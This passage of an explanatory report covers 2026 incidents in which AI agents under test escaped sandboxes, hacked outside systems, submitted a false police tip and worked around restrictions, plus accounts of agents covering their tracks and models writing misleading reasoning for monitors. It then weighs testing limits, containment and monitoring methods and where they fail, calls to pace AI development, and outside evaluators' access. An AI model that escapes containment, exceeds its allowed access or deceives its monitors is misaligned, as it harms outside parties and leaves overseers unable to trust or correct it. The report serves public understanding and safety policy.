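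The September incident did much less damage than the July breach, and OpenAI rated it less severe, but it happened after two months of work on containment. On 28 July OpenAI had said it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face breach. By late September, Kahn writes, it had acknowledged dozens of other cases of unauthorised activity by agents under test, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. In some cases, agents had leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

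OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 23 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Frontier models no longer have internet access during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and evaluation, which the company tested by having its strongest models search for ways out. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. Instead of restarting the run it interrupted in September, OpenAI plans a new one with more training against this kind of behaviour.

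### The Altman and Brockman essay

Altman and Brockman wrote on 30 November that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". They used it to argue that AI companies should agree on shared limits, so that a cautious developer does not simply fall behind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out the essay's two principles:

- There should be a limit on how capable AI can become relative to people, and it can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve.
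- Before a developer passes each capability threshold, it should have to show that it has enough safeguards.

The essay proposes perplexity as the measure of capability and suggests that the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. It does not say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Both principles require tests. A developer can measure perplexity without letting a model act, but it probably cannot show that its safeguards work without giving a capable model the chance to get around them. A company that paused all evaluation could not produce the evidence it needed to pass the next threshold.

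### Anthropic's incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own hacking tests and reported that its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems. Two of the companies were unaware until Anthropic told them, according to 千龙网. A broader review covered 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the break-ins to a configuration error. An outside partner had built the tests, and the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the test computers were online. One model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and another uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software.

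These cases differ from OpenAI's because the models did not have to break out of anything. They are weaker evidence that Claude would knowingly attack a stranger, but the harm to outsiders was no smaller. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a similar error at a testing company working for Meta. The error let one of Meta's models hack an outside system.

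On 9 October Anthropic published another report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

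In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it needed no hacking skill to fill in a web form. It only had to have a live internet connection and misjudge where its task ended. A safety framework that reserves its strictest precautions for models with dangerous capabilities would probably not have prevented this.

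### The argument for limiting tests

A test that only asks a model questions produces just a score. When the tester gives the model tools and a network, the model can change things on other people's computers, just as it could after release, so the test is already a use of the model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, as saying after the breach, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He was arguing for earlier testing, but his reasoning also applies to the tests themselves, since he expected a capable, misaligned model to do harm during internal evaluations.

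A test can be more dangerous than ordinary use. The developer has removed safeguards to see the model's full ability and instructed the model to attack something, and some of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise surrounding systems during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. At a briefing in September, Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI suggested that running models with "cyber safeguards off" had potentially contributed to some of the recent incidents, as Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'*.

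The number of incidents also depends on how many tests developers run. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, so at that rate a developer that ran a million such tests would expect about 21 incidents. Better configuration could bring the rate close to zero, because the incidents came from one partner's faulty set-up. But developers are running more and longer tests, so they have to keep reducing the risk of each run to prevent the total number of incidents from rising.

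The people at risk also gain little from the test and have no chance to refuse it. Hugging Face had to repair its servers after a test that taught OpenAI something about its own model. A security firm gets permission before it attacks a client's systems, but nobody had asked Hugging Face. Cost can give developers a reason to put outsiders at risk. A client asked EquiStamp, which builds tests for AI developers, for a harder hacking benchmark based on serious, unpublished flaws. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, told Axios that buying knowledge of one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a benchmark with 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million. One frontier AI company dismissed the concern and said its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would save money but shift the risk to the software's owners.

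### The argument against limiting them

The earlier reply to critics of testing, that an ability exists whether or not anyone has measured it, also applies here, and Astra is an example. OpenAI rated Astra Critical because it scored well on hacking benchmarks and, in expert-led tests, broke through the defences of a hardened browser and an operating system. The rating led to stricter isolation, more monitoring and limits on who could use the model's most advanced hacking skills. Without those tests, OpenAI would have had the same model with weaker protection.

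Gentler tests might also have missed the behaviour that caused the trouble. On 20 July OpenAI described a new model that kept looking for ways to act outside its sandbox where earlier models would have stopped and reported to the user. A developer learns about this persistence only by giving a model a long task with real obstacles. A limit on tests at careful companies also would not bind criminals, and OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including some with public weights, to reach comparable abilities soon.

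The strength of this reply depends on what else the developer stops. A company that pauses its tests but keeps training the model and letting staff use it takes most of the same risks and knows less about them. OpenAI avoided this in September by halting training and tool use along with evaluation. A company could comply with a demand to stop only the risky tests, like the one from state attorneys general, and still keep using the models.

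A developer cannot keep up a complete halt unless it is willing to abandon the model, because it needs test results to know whether restarting is safe. So the practical disagreement is mostly about which tests to run and how to contain them. The case for a limit is strongest for one narrow kind of test, in which a model with its safeguards off is told to attack something and can reach the live internet. OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved away from such tests.

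### Safer ways to test, and what they miss

**Isolation** keeps the realistic tasks but removes network access, so its protection depends on how secure the sandbox is. OpenAI's sandboxes failed in July because of flaws nobody knew about, and Anthropic's partner left a connection open by mistake. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that it is hard to make a sandbox "secure against a thing that is much smarter than you". Altman seems to agree, since *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint podcast, 2026) presents sandboxing superhuman models as a dilemma he regards as unsolved.

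Even a perfectly isolated test can give misleading results. An offline copy of the internet has no strangers, live services or new information, so a model may fail a task there that it could complete in the real world. It may also recognise the copy as a test. Results are just as hard to interpret when a model has been told that everything around it is simulated but can reach the real internet. If it then attacks a real website, the attack shows its skill but very little about how it would treat a website it knew to be real.

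OpenAI used a simulation to check whether Astra would behave better than its predecessor. Staff took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting targets nearby, so that a model could try to compromise the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This large difference is good evidence that training can change this behaviour, but weaker evidence that Astra would never do it. A common statistical rule estimates the highest plausible rate by dividing three by the number of tests, so a model that makes no attempt in 300 independent tests could still have a true rate as high as about 1%. At that rate, a thousand real runs would produce about ten attempts. A model might also avoid the targets only because it recognised them as bait.

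**Staged tests** start small and give the model more time, tools or freedom only after it has behaved well. OpenAI did this in August, when it held back its largest run and carried out smaller-scale training and evaluations first. Staging limits the damage from unexpected behaviour early on, but it is poor at revealing behaviour that appears only at full scale. The agents behind the July breach used an unusually large amount of reasoning and made progress by pooling discoveries from separate runs, and no model had ever solved most of the tasks they discussed. A first stage with a few agents, short time limits and solvable tasks might have shown no problems.

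**Live monitoring** lets the test go ahead and interrupts it if something goes wrong. In September OpenAI's monitors worked, but the shutdown mechanism failed. Even if it had worked, the agent could have been online for up to 15 minutes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company built that blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking the action is safer for outsiders, but the tester never sees what the model would have done next, so the result is only a lower bound on its ability. Monitors that read a model's reasoning also depend on that reasoning being an accurate record. Chan's colleague Sam Manning said that agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to cover their tracks and modify their reasoning transcripts. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents'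 records "super, super unreliable", according to Gioino.

**Scoring text** removes almost all of the risk to outsiders, because the model never acts. Testers can measure the model's loss, give it sets of questions, or grade a written plan that nobody carries out. But such tests would have revealed very little of what went wrong in July, when models persisted for days, chained several flaws together and took up goals from other agents. A written plan also doesn't show whether an attack would work, or whether the model could recover when a step failed.

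A developer can combine these methods, for example by scoring text often, running isolated tests when the scores change, and allowing longer, less restricted tests only under live monitoring. That would greatly reduce the chance of another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. A model's behavior in a closed environment would still differ from its behavior with a real connection, and its users may be the first to find out by how much.

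### When the finding itself is dangerous

These methods all guard against what a model does during a test, but some tests produce knowledge that is dangerous however well the developer contains the model. While OpenAI was scoring Astra on a set of 20 recently disclosed browser flaws, the model found and used two others that were previously unknown. OpenAI could report those to the software's maintainers, who could fix them. A weakness in the mathematics of encryption is much harder to repair, because banks, governments and phone makers all have to replace their systems.

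OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government in late November and early December that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in existing encryption, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026). The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and protects codes for the US government, had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research. According to Digg's summary of the report, any further work would go to a small team coordinating with the agency.

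In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The NSA has urged organisations to move faster to newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, brought their own deadlines for the change forward to the first half of 2027.

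The request is easier to defend than a general limit on testing. A pause gives defenders time to replace weak systems while fewer people know the details. But it could also delay the repair. Altman said in the interview published by 凤凰网 that designing encryption to resist attack means first working out where attacks would come from, and that those attacks may well work on the old systems too, so research that helps with the repair is hard to separate from research that makes the problem worse. He thinks governments should decide who does this work and who sees the results, and in what order.

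Secrecy also helps only while nobody else makes the same discovery. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Altman likewise expects many models around the world to become good enough at mathematics to find serious flaws in today's encryption. If he is right, the NSA's pause could allow some time to replace that encryption, but probably not much.

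## July to November 2026: what employees and executives asked for

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that appeared on 28 July, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic asked the US government to help make it possible to slow the whole field. The statement came a week after OpenAI explained how its models had broken into Hugging Face, and four months before the NSA asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. By the end of November, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a coordinated slowdown, and Meta's had rejected the idea.

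### The request and the people who signed it

The signers write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of building their successors. They see a real risk that capabilities would then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and they say competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. Their single request is that the US government support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...".

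Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, noted on the day of publication that the signers want the option to slow down later and are not calling for a stop. They do not name a capability threshold, describe the tools for doing so or propose who would decide to use them, so the government could do everything they ask without delaying any training run.

The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day and 1,293 by the morning of 30 July, according to Notebookcheck. Andrew Trask compared the first evening's names with staff numbers from LinkedIn, and Mowshowitz reproduces his count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

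| Company | Signatures | Share of staff | Senior signers include | Company endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | Chief executive Dario Amodei and co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah | Yes |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen | Yes |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% | DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon | None reported |
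| Meta | Not in the count | Not in the count | Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and director of alignment and risk, Summer Yue | None reported |

After one day, about 4% of the staff at the first three companies had signed. Such an early count is weak evidence of what the other 96% thought, but the signers included many of the people who decide what these companies build. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) also lists staff of two start-ups, Thinking Machines and Inherent Laboratories. Mowshowitz found only one conspicuous absence, SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI). None of the first twenty signers listed on the website works for a Chinese developer.

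Altman is not among those twenty either, though he said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

### Different reasons for signing

Some signers want an actual slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and writes that people must coordinate to slow it to survive. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thinks the world may soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development, and thinks it is prudent to build the necessary trust and infrastructure in advance.

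Danny Sawyer of Google signed the same text, although he believed that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He preferred a planned approach to a panicked one in a crisis, The Decoder reports. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become sprawling. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether slowing would ever be necessary but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for it.

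They also differ on who should act. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wants the labs to start designing mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved. Christian Ryan of Anthropic thinks American support is essential to the liberties of the free world.

The thousand people who signed were supporting the option to slow down, not necessarily a slowdown itself. Carroll and Sawyer can both want that option, but they would probably disagree about when to use it, and the wording let them postpone that question.

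### Why slowing together depends on measurement

Companies cannot agree to slow down at a given level of capability unless they can tell when a model has reached it. Under *Coordinated pausing*, an earlier proposal by Alaga and Schuett, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a test finds one, the model's developer pauses some of its work and tells the others, who pause related work too. They all resume once they have adequate precautions. A capability that the tests miss would not trigger a pause.

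Measurement also affects whether a company has a reason to keep its word. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs to players in the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Suppose two companies each value both slowing down at 3 and both racing at 1. A company gets 4 if it races while the other slows, and 0 if it slows while the other races. If nobody can check whether the companies slow down, each does better by racing.

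Now suppose each company has a probability q of detecting that the other is cheating, and starts racing at once if it does. The expected value of cheating becomes

4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q

Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating is the worse choice once q is above one third. The numbers are invented, but they show that even an imperfect measurement could sustain an agreement. If detection took months, the cheater would keep part of its lead, and q would have to be higher. A company that values joint racing above joint slowing has no reason to sign, so measurement cannot help in that case.

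The measurement also has to work the same way at every company. If an agreement applies once a model solves half of a set of research tasks, a company that puts great effort into elicitation might find that its model solves 55%, while another with an equally capable model uses a plain prompt and reports 40%. Only the more careful company would have to slow down, so the agreement would reward bad testing. To avoid this, outsiders would have to check how each company tests, or the companies would need a measurement that depends less on elicitation, such as the perplexity limit OpenAI proposed in November.

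### Amodei's essay

On 8 or 9 September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused AI companies of acting irresponsibly. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reported that others inside and outside the industry had raised similar concerns. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, writing in a personal capacity, called for a slowdown.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is the Hugging Face breach. Amodei thinks that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than those involved in the breach, could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of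 hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. This is his own forecast, and nobody had tested a model at anything near that scale.

He proposes to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", but adds that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

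Amodei proposes three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company, with access like that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as possible. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei says some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Geoff Penington of OpenAI had raised the same problem when he signed the July statement, citing antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

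Amodei says he did not support a pause in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the danger. An agreement to secure that time would have to define those levels and include a way to recognise them.

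Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He sketches a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself without people controlling the process), and pacing of the frontier. The last two would require regulators to measure how quickly models are improving as well as how capable they are.

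Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Someone who doubts Amodei's claim has less reason to accept slowing as a substitute for stopping.

### Altman's remarks

Both companies had been moving towards this position since June. That month, Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause AI development, but only if major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, stopped together under rules everyone could verify (Philstar, 2026). The following week, OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

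On 29 July Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had talked with White House officials about the "need to pace it as the models get more capable", and that he thought this was in everyone's interest. In September he told employees at a staff meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with other labs, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). He acknowledged that competitors might refuse.

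He was willing to discuss this possibility but was far from committing to it. Two weeks later, OpenAI stopped training and testing its newest models without waiting for anyone, after an agent got around its internet restrictions.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive in July and its chairman by October, has supported the general idea. He published his own proposals for AI governance in July. Anthropic's Jack Clark called them "excellent" and said everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). When Amodei's first essay came out, Hassabis wrote that the details needed work but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

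Hassabis sounded warier in October. In a Wall Street Journal interview, summarised by 程 (2026) in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, he said it was a mistake to regulate something people do not yet fully understand, because bad regulation does more harm than none. Favouring coordination is consistent with distrusting new laws, but Amodei's plan relies on government support, and without a law it is hard to see what would bind a company that refuses to take part. Google itself does not appear to have said whether it would slow down alongside its rivals.

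Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected calls for an industrywide AI slowdown. In July he argued in The Wall Street Journal that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions", according to Semafor. In September he said, "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them." *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, 2026) reports that he considers market incentives and legal liability the best safeguards. He also said that Meta had delayed its own Muse models (*Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months*, Business Times, 2026) and that a company with safety concerns can pause by itself (*Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

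Meta's delay and OpenAI's pauses support his last point, since they show that companies do sometimes slow down alone, at least for weeks or months. His argument about customers is weaker, because Hugging Face was not a customer for the agents that broke into its servers. Liability does cover harm to outsiders, but a court can order compensation only after the damage, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

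Zuckerberg also seems to think that everyone is better off if all the companies keep going. If so, better measurement would not persuade him to join. In October, Forlini (2026) concluded in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* that Meta's progress had ended any hope of pacing, since coordination fails if one party does not comply. That conclusion is too strong if the government can make Meta comply, and this possibility is a good reason for the July signers to have addressed Washington instead of their own executives.

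Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, has also said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right" and repeated his view that artificial general intelligence is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). He did not say that SpaceX would slow down, and the company does not appear to have published its own position.

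### What staff told Axios in November

On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described the debate inside the two companies, using more than two dozen unnamed sources. The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were difficult and perhaps impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release such models safely.

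The sources disagreed about what to do:

- Some insiders think the problem is fixable. The companies would then need time, and a test that can tell a real fix from good behaviour that a model puts on for its testers.
- Another option under debate is to keep future frontier models inside the companies, which could still sell products based on them for science, mathematics or business. That would limit misuse by customers, but it would not remove the dangers inside a company that METR had described in January 2025, such as theft of the weights. It would also leave the strongest AI with a few institutions, which is what Zuckerberg objects to.
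- Others say the companies should stop training new models entirely. This goes well beyond the July statement and beyond anything Amodei or Altman has proposed.

Several employees also said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson responded to the proposal to withhold models by saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and that it may slow down or hold back even when that is costly. Anthropic pointed to its delay in pretraining a recent model. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denies that its models have been hard to control.

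Readers cannot tell from the article how many of the sources work at each company, what they have seen firsthand, or how many hold each view. By Trask's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together have about 16,000 employees, so two dozen people would be roughly 0.15% of the staff. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the article is poor evidence of how common these fears are. The claim that the models are hard to contain has better support, because OpenAI has published accounts of its models escaping from test environments, and signers of the July statement expressed similar worries under their own names.

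### Critics who want more, and critics who see self-interest

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the July statement progress but accused the signers of "softpedaling". He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge was likely to collapse, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising its potential for better commutes. He doubts that security measures or oversight could restrain a self-improving AI. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research gets out of control.

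Mowshowitz agrees with Soares's wording but thinks that far fewer people would have signed a statement that said "stop". Sawyer's comment suggests that Mowshowitz is right. Without that word, however, a company can endorse the statement and change nothing, and neither company's endorsement included a promise to slow down. A reader of Mowshowitz's post made the related objection that open letters from employees work when they pressure the employees' own managers, whereas this one is meant to change the policy of a government reluctant to give international bodies control of important decisions.

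Other critics distrust the executives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but describes his plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". He writes that the company was winning the race and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay its public share sale. Karpf thinks the industry should not design its own regulation, and that outside monitors have little power unless a government backs them.

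A limit that applies equally to everyone tends to favour whoever is ahead when it starts. But OpenAI supported pacing too, even though by Karpf's own account it was losing to Anthropic. Both companies might still gain at the expense of competitors further back. OpenAI also had a practical reason to want a slowdown in September, because it was so short of computing power that it had suspended new subscriptions to its $200-a-month plan. These incentives give governments a reason to be careful about letting the companies choose the measurement and apply it to themselves, though they don't show that the danger is imaginary.

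### The risk of losing ground to China

Another objection is that a slowdown would end the United States' lead over China. Amodei shares the concern, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The size of the lead limits how much American companies can delay AI development if China doesn't slow down too. Suppose they are eight months ahead and cut their speed in half while Chinese developers continue at full speed. China catches up after 16 months, at a level the Americans would have reached in eight months at full speed. The slowdown has delayed that level by eight months, which equals the original lead. Slowing by a quarter or by three quarters would produce the same delay.

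Amodei wants an extra year or two. American companies could gain that time by slowing down alone only if they led Chinese developers by at least that long, or if Chinese developers depended on American models enough to slow down too. He therefore wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls, which restrict Chinese access to advanced chips.

The July signers partly avoid the objection by asking for an international effort. But their tools would then also have to work on Chinese models, at companies where no American evaluators work. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two governments respond to an accident, but it would not let either check how capable the other country's models are.

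## 2026: outside evaluators inside the companies

If AI companies agreed to slow down, someone independent would have to check what each reported about its own models. In 2026 METR began doing this kind of checking inside several companies, using their unreleased models or their internal records. In its most detailed assessment, published on 5 November, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

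### Why a developer's own figures need checking

A developer chooses how hard to push a model in a test and which results to publish. It also has something to lose from a high score, which may oblige it to add safeguards or delay a release. Even a developer acting in good faith can reason badly. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed the dangers of AI that automates research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and judged that it did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI would substantially speed up research before automating it fully.

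An insider can also see when a company's public summary is less informative than its private one. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's next risk report, from August. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

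The difference matters because companies attach consequences to thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

To check claims like these, an evaluator needs several kinds of access:

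- **The model at several stages.** A finished model may hide an ability that an earlier checkpoint shows openly, and some models never become products at all.
- **Its training history.** A high score means less if the developer trained the model on similar tasks. The same is true of good behaviour. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes how hard it is to tell whether a company has simply taught its models to game the tests of alignment.
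- **Records of internal use.** They show how much of the company's work the model already does, and what went wrong along the way.
- **Staff.** They can explain what an internal figure measures and describe problems that nobody wrote down.

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to them, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the information to outside evaluators, who publish their conclusions and some of the evidence. Anthropic says these evaluators should own no shares in the developer and not depend on it financially or operationally.

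### Testers' working conditions in July 2026

Most outside testers had far less access than this. In the week after OpenAI explained the Hugging Face breach, some told Axios that they were getting much less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit. For example, a hacking test that requires 500 runs of six hours each would take just over six days on a connection that can handle 20 runs at once. If three organisations shared the connection equally, each would need almost 19 days.

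Harder tests also use more computing power, so costs were rising just as the older, cheaper benchmarks were becoming less useful. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, spoke of a "crisis in benchmarking". If every model scores 95%, he said, developers may be training on the test. Cisco built a private benchmark for its own security models because it had no better way to measure them.

Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, attributed the short deadlines and limited access to the fact that developers let outsiders test their private models voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. A tester who needs access to the next model has a reason to soften criticism of the current one. METR's experience is a partial counterexample, since it published its unfavourable review of Anthropic's reasoning in May and Anthropic gave it far deeper access in August. But outsiders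 can't tell how often other testers have held back criticism.

Government institutes also depend on developers' consent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute rely on voluntary arrangements for access around a model's release. No American or British statute appears to give either institute the right to examine a model during training, and California's SB 53 gives outside evaluators no right to enter a company. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, have only pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

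### The case for outside testing during training

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to start much earlier, and more time before release would not satisfy him. If a misaligned model can already do harm "during training or internal evals", as Axios quotes him, an outside test timed to the launch comes after the danger has begun.

The July breach supports his argument, because most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. A rule requiring outside testing before every release would not have covered that model.

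Testing during training has its own drawbacks. A checkpoint's results go out of date as training continues, so evaluators would have to repeat work that they already struggle to finish once. Each additional person with access to an unfinished model also adds a way it could be stolen. These problems are smaller if outside evaluators examine the developer's own results and records as training proceeds, and run new tests only where the records leave doubt. They would then have to trust that the records were complete.

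### METR's two rounds of assessment

METR lists two risk assessment exercises on its website, one from February to March 2026 and the other from August to October. In the first, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how the companies used those models themselves. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the work. METR's staff tested the models on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. They studied incidents the companies had privately reported to them and asked how each company monitored its agents. One researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, to test the software that monitors its agents for severe misbehaviour.

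A test before release helps decide whether a company should put one particular model on the market. In its first round, METR instead assessed the most capable internal models of four companies over a period of time, including models that the public might never see. Suppose a company releases models in January and July, and its staff start using a new model in February. An evaluator who comes every three months will see that model by May, while one who comes only for releases will first see it in July, or never if the company doesn't release it. METR considers periodic assessments much more promising than release-day ones for judging the risk from misaligned models, but a company may start using a much stronger model the day after the evaluators leave.

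METR now recommends that assessments cover alignment, control, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Assessing alignment includes studying the developer's internal incidents and asking whether training might have hidden signs of worse problems. Assessing control means asking whether the company's own AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.

Anthropic appears to be the only developer that took part in the second round, which dealt with acceleration. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data it received, which included measurements from pretraining and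 reinforcement learning, the computation used for training in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts of how a future model would perform.

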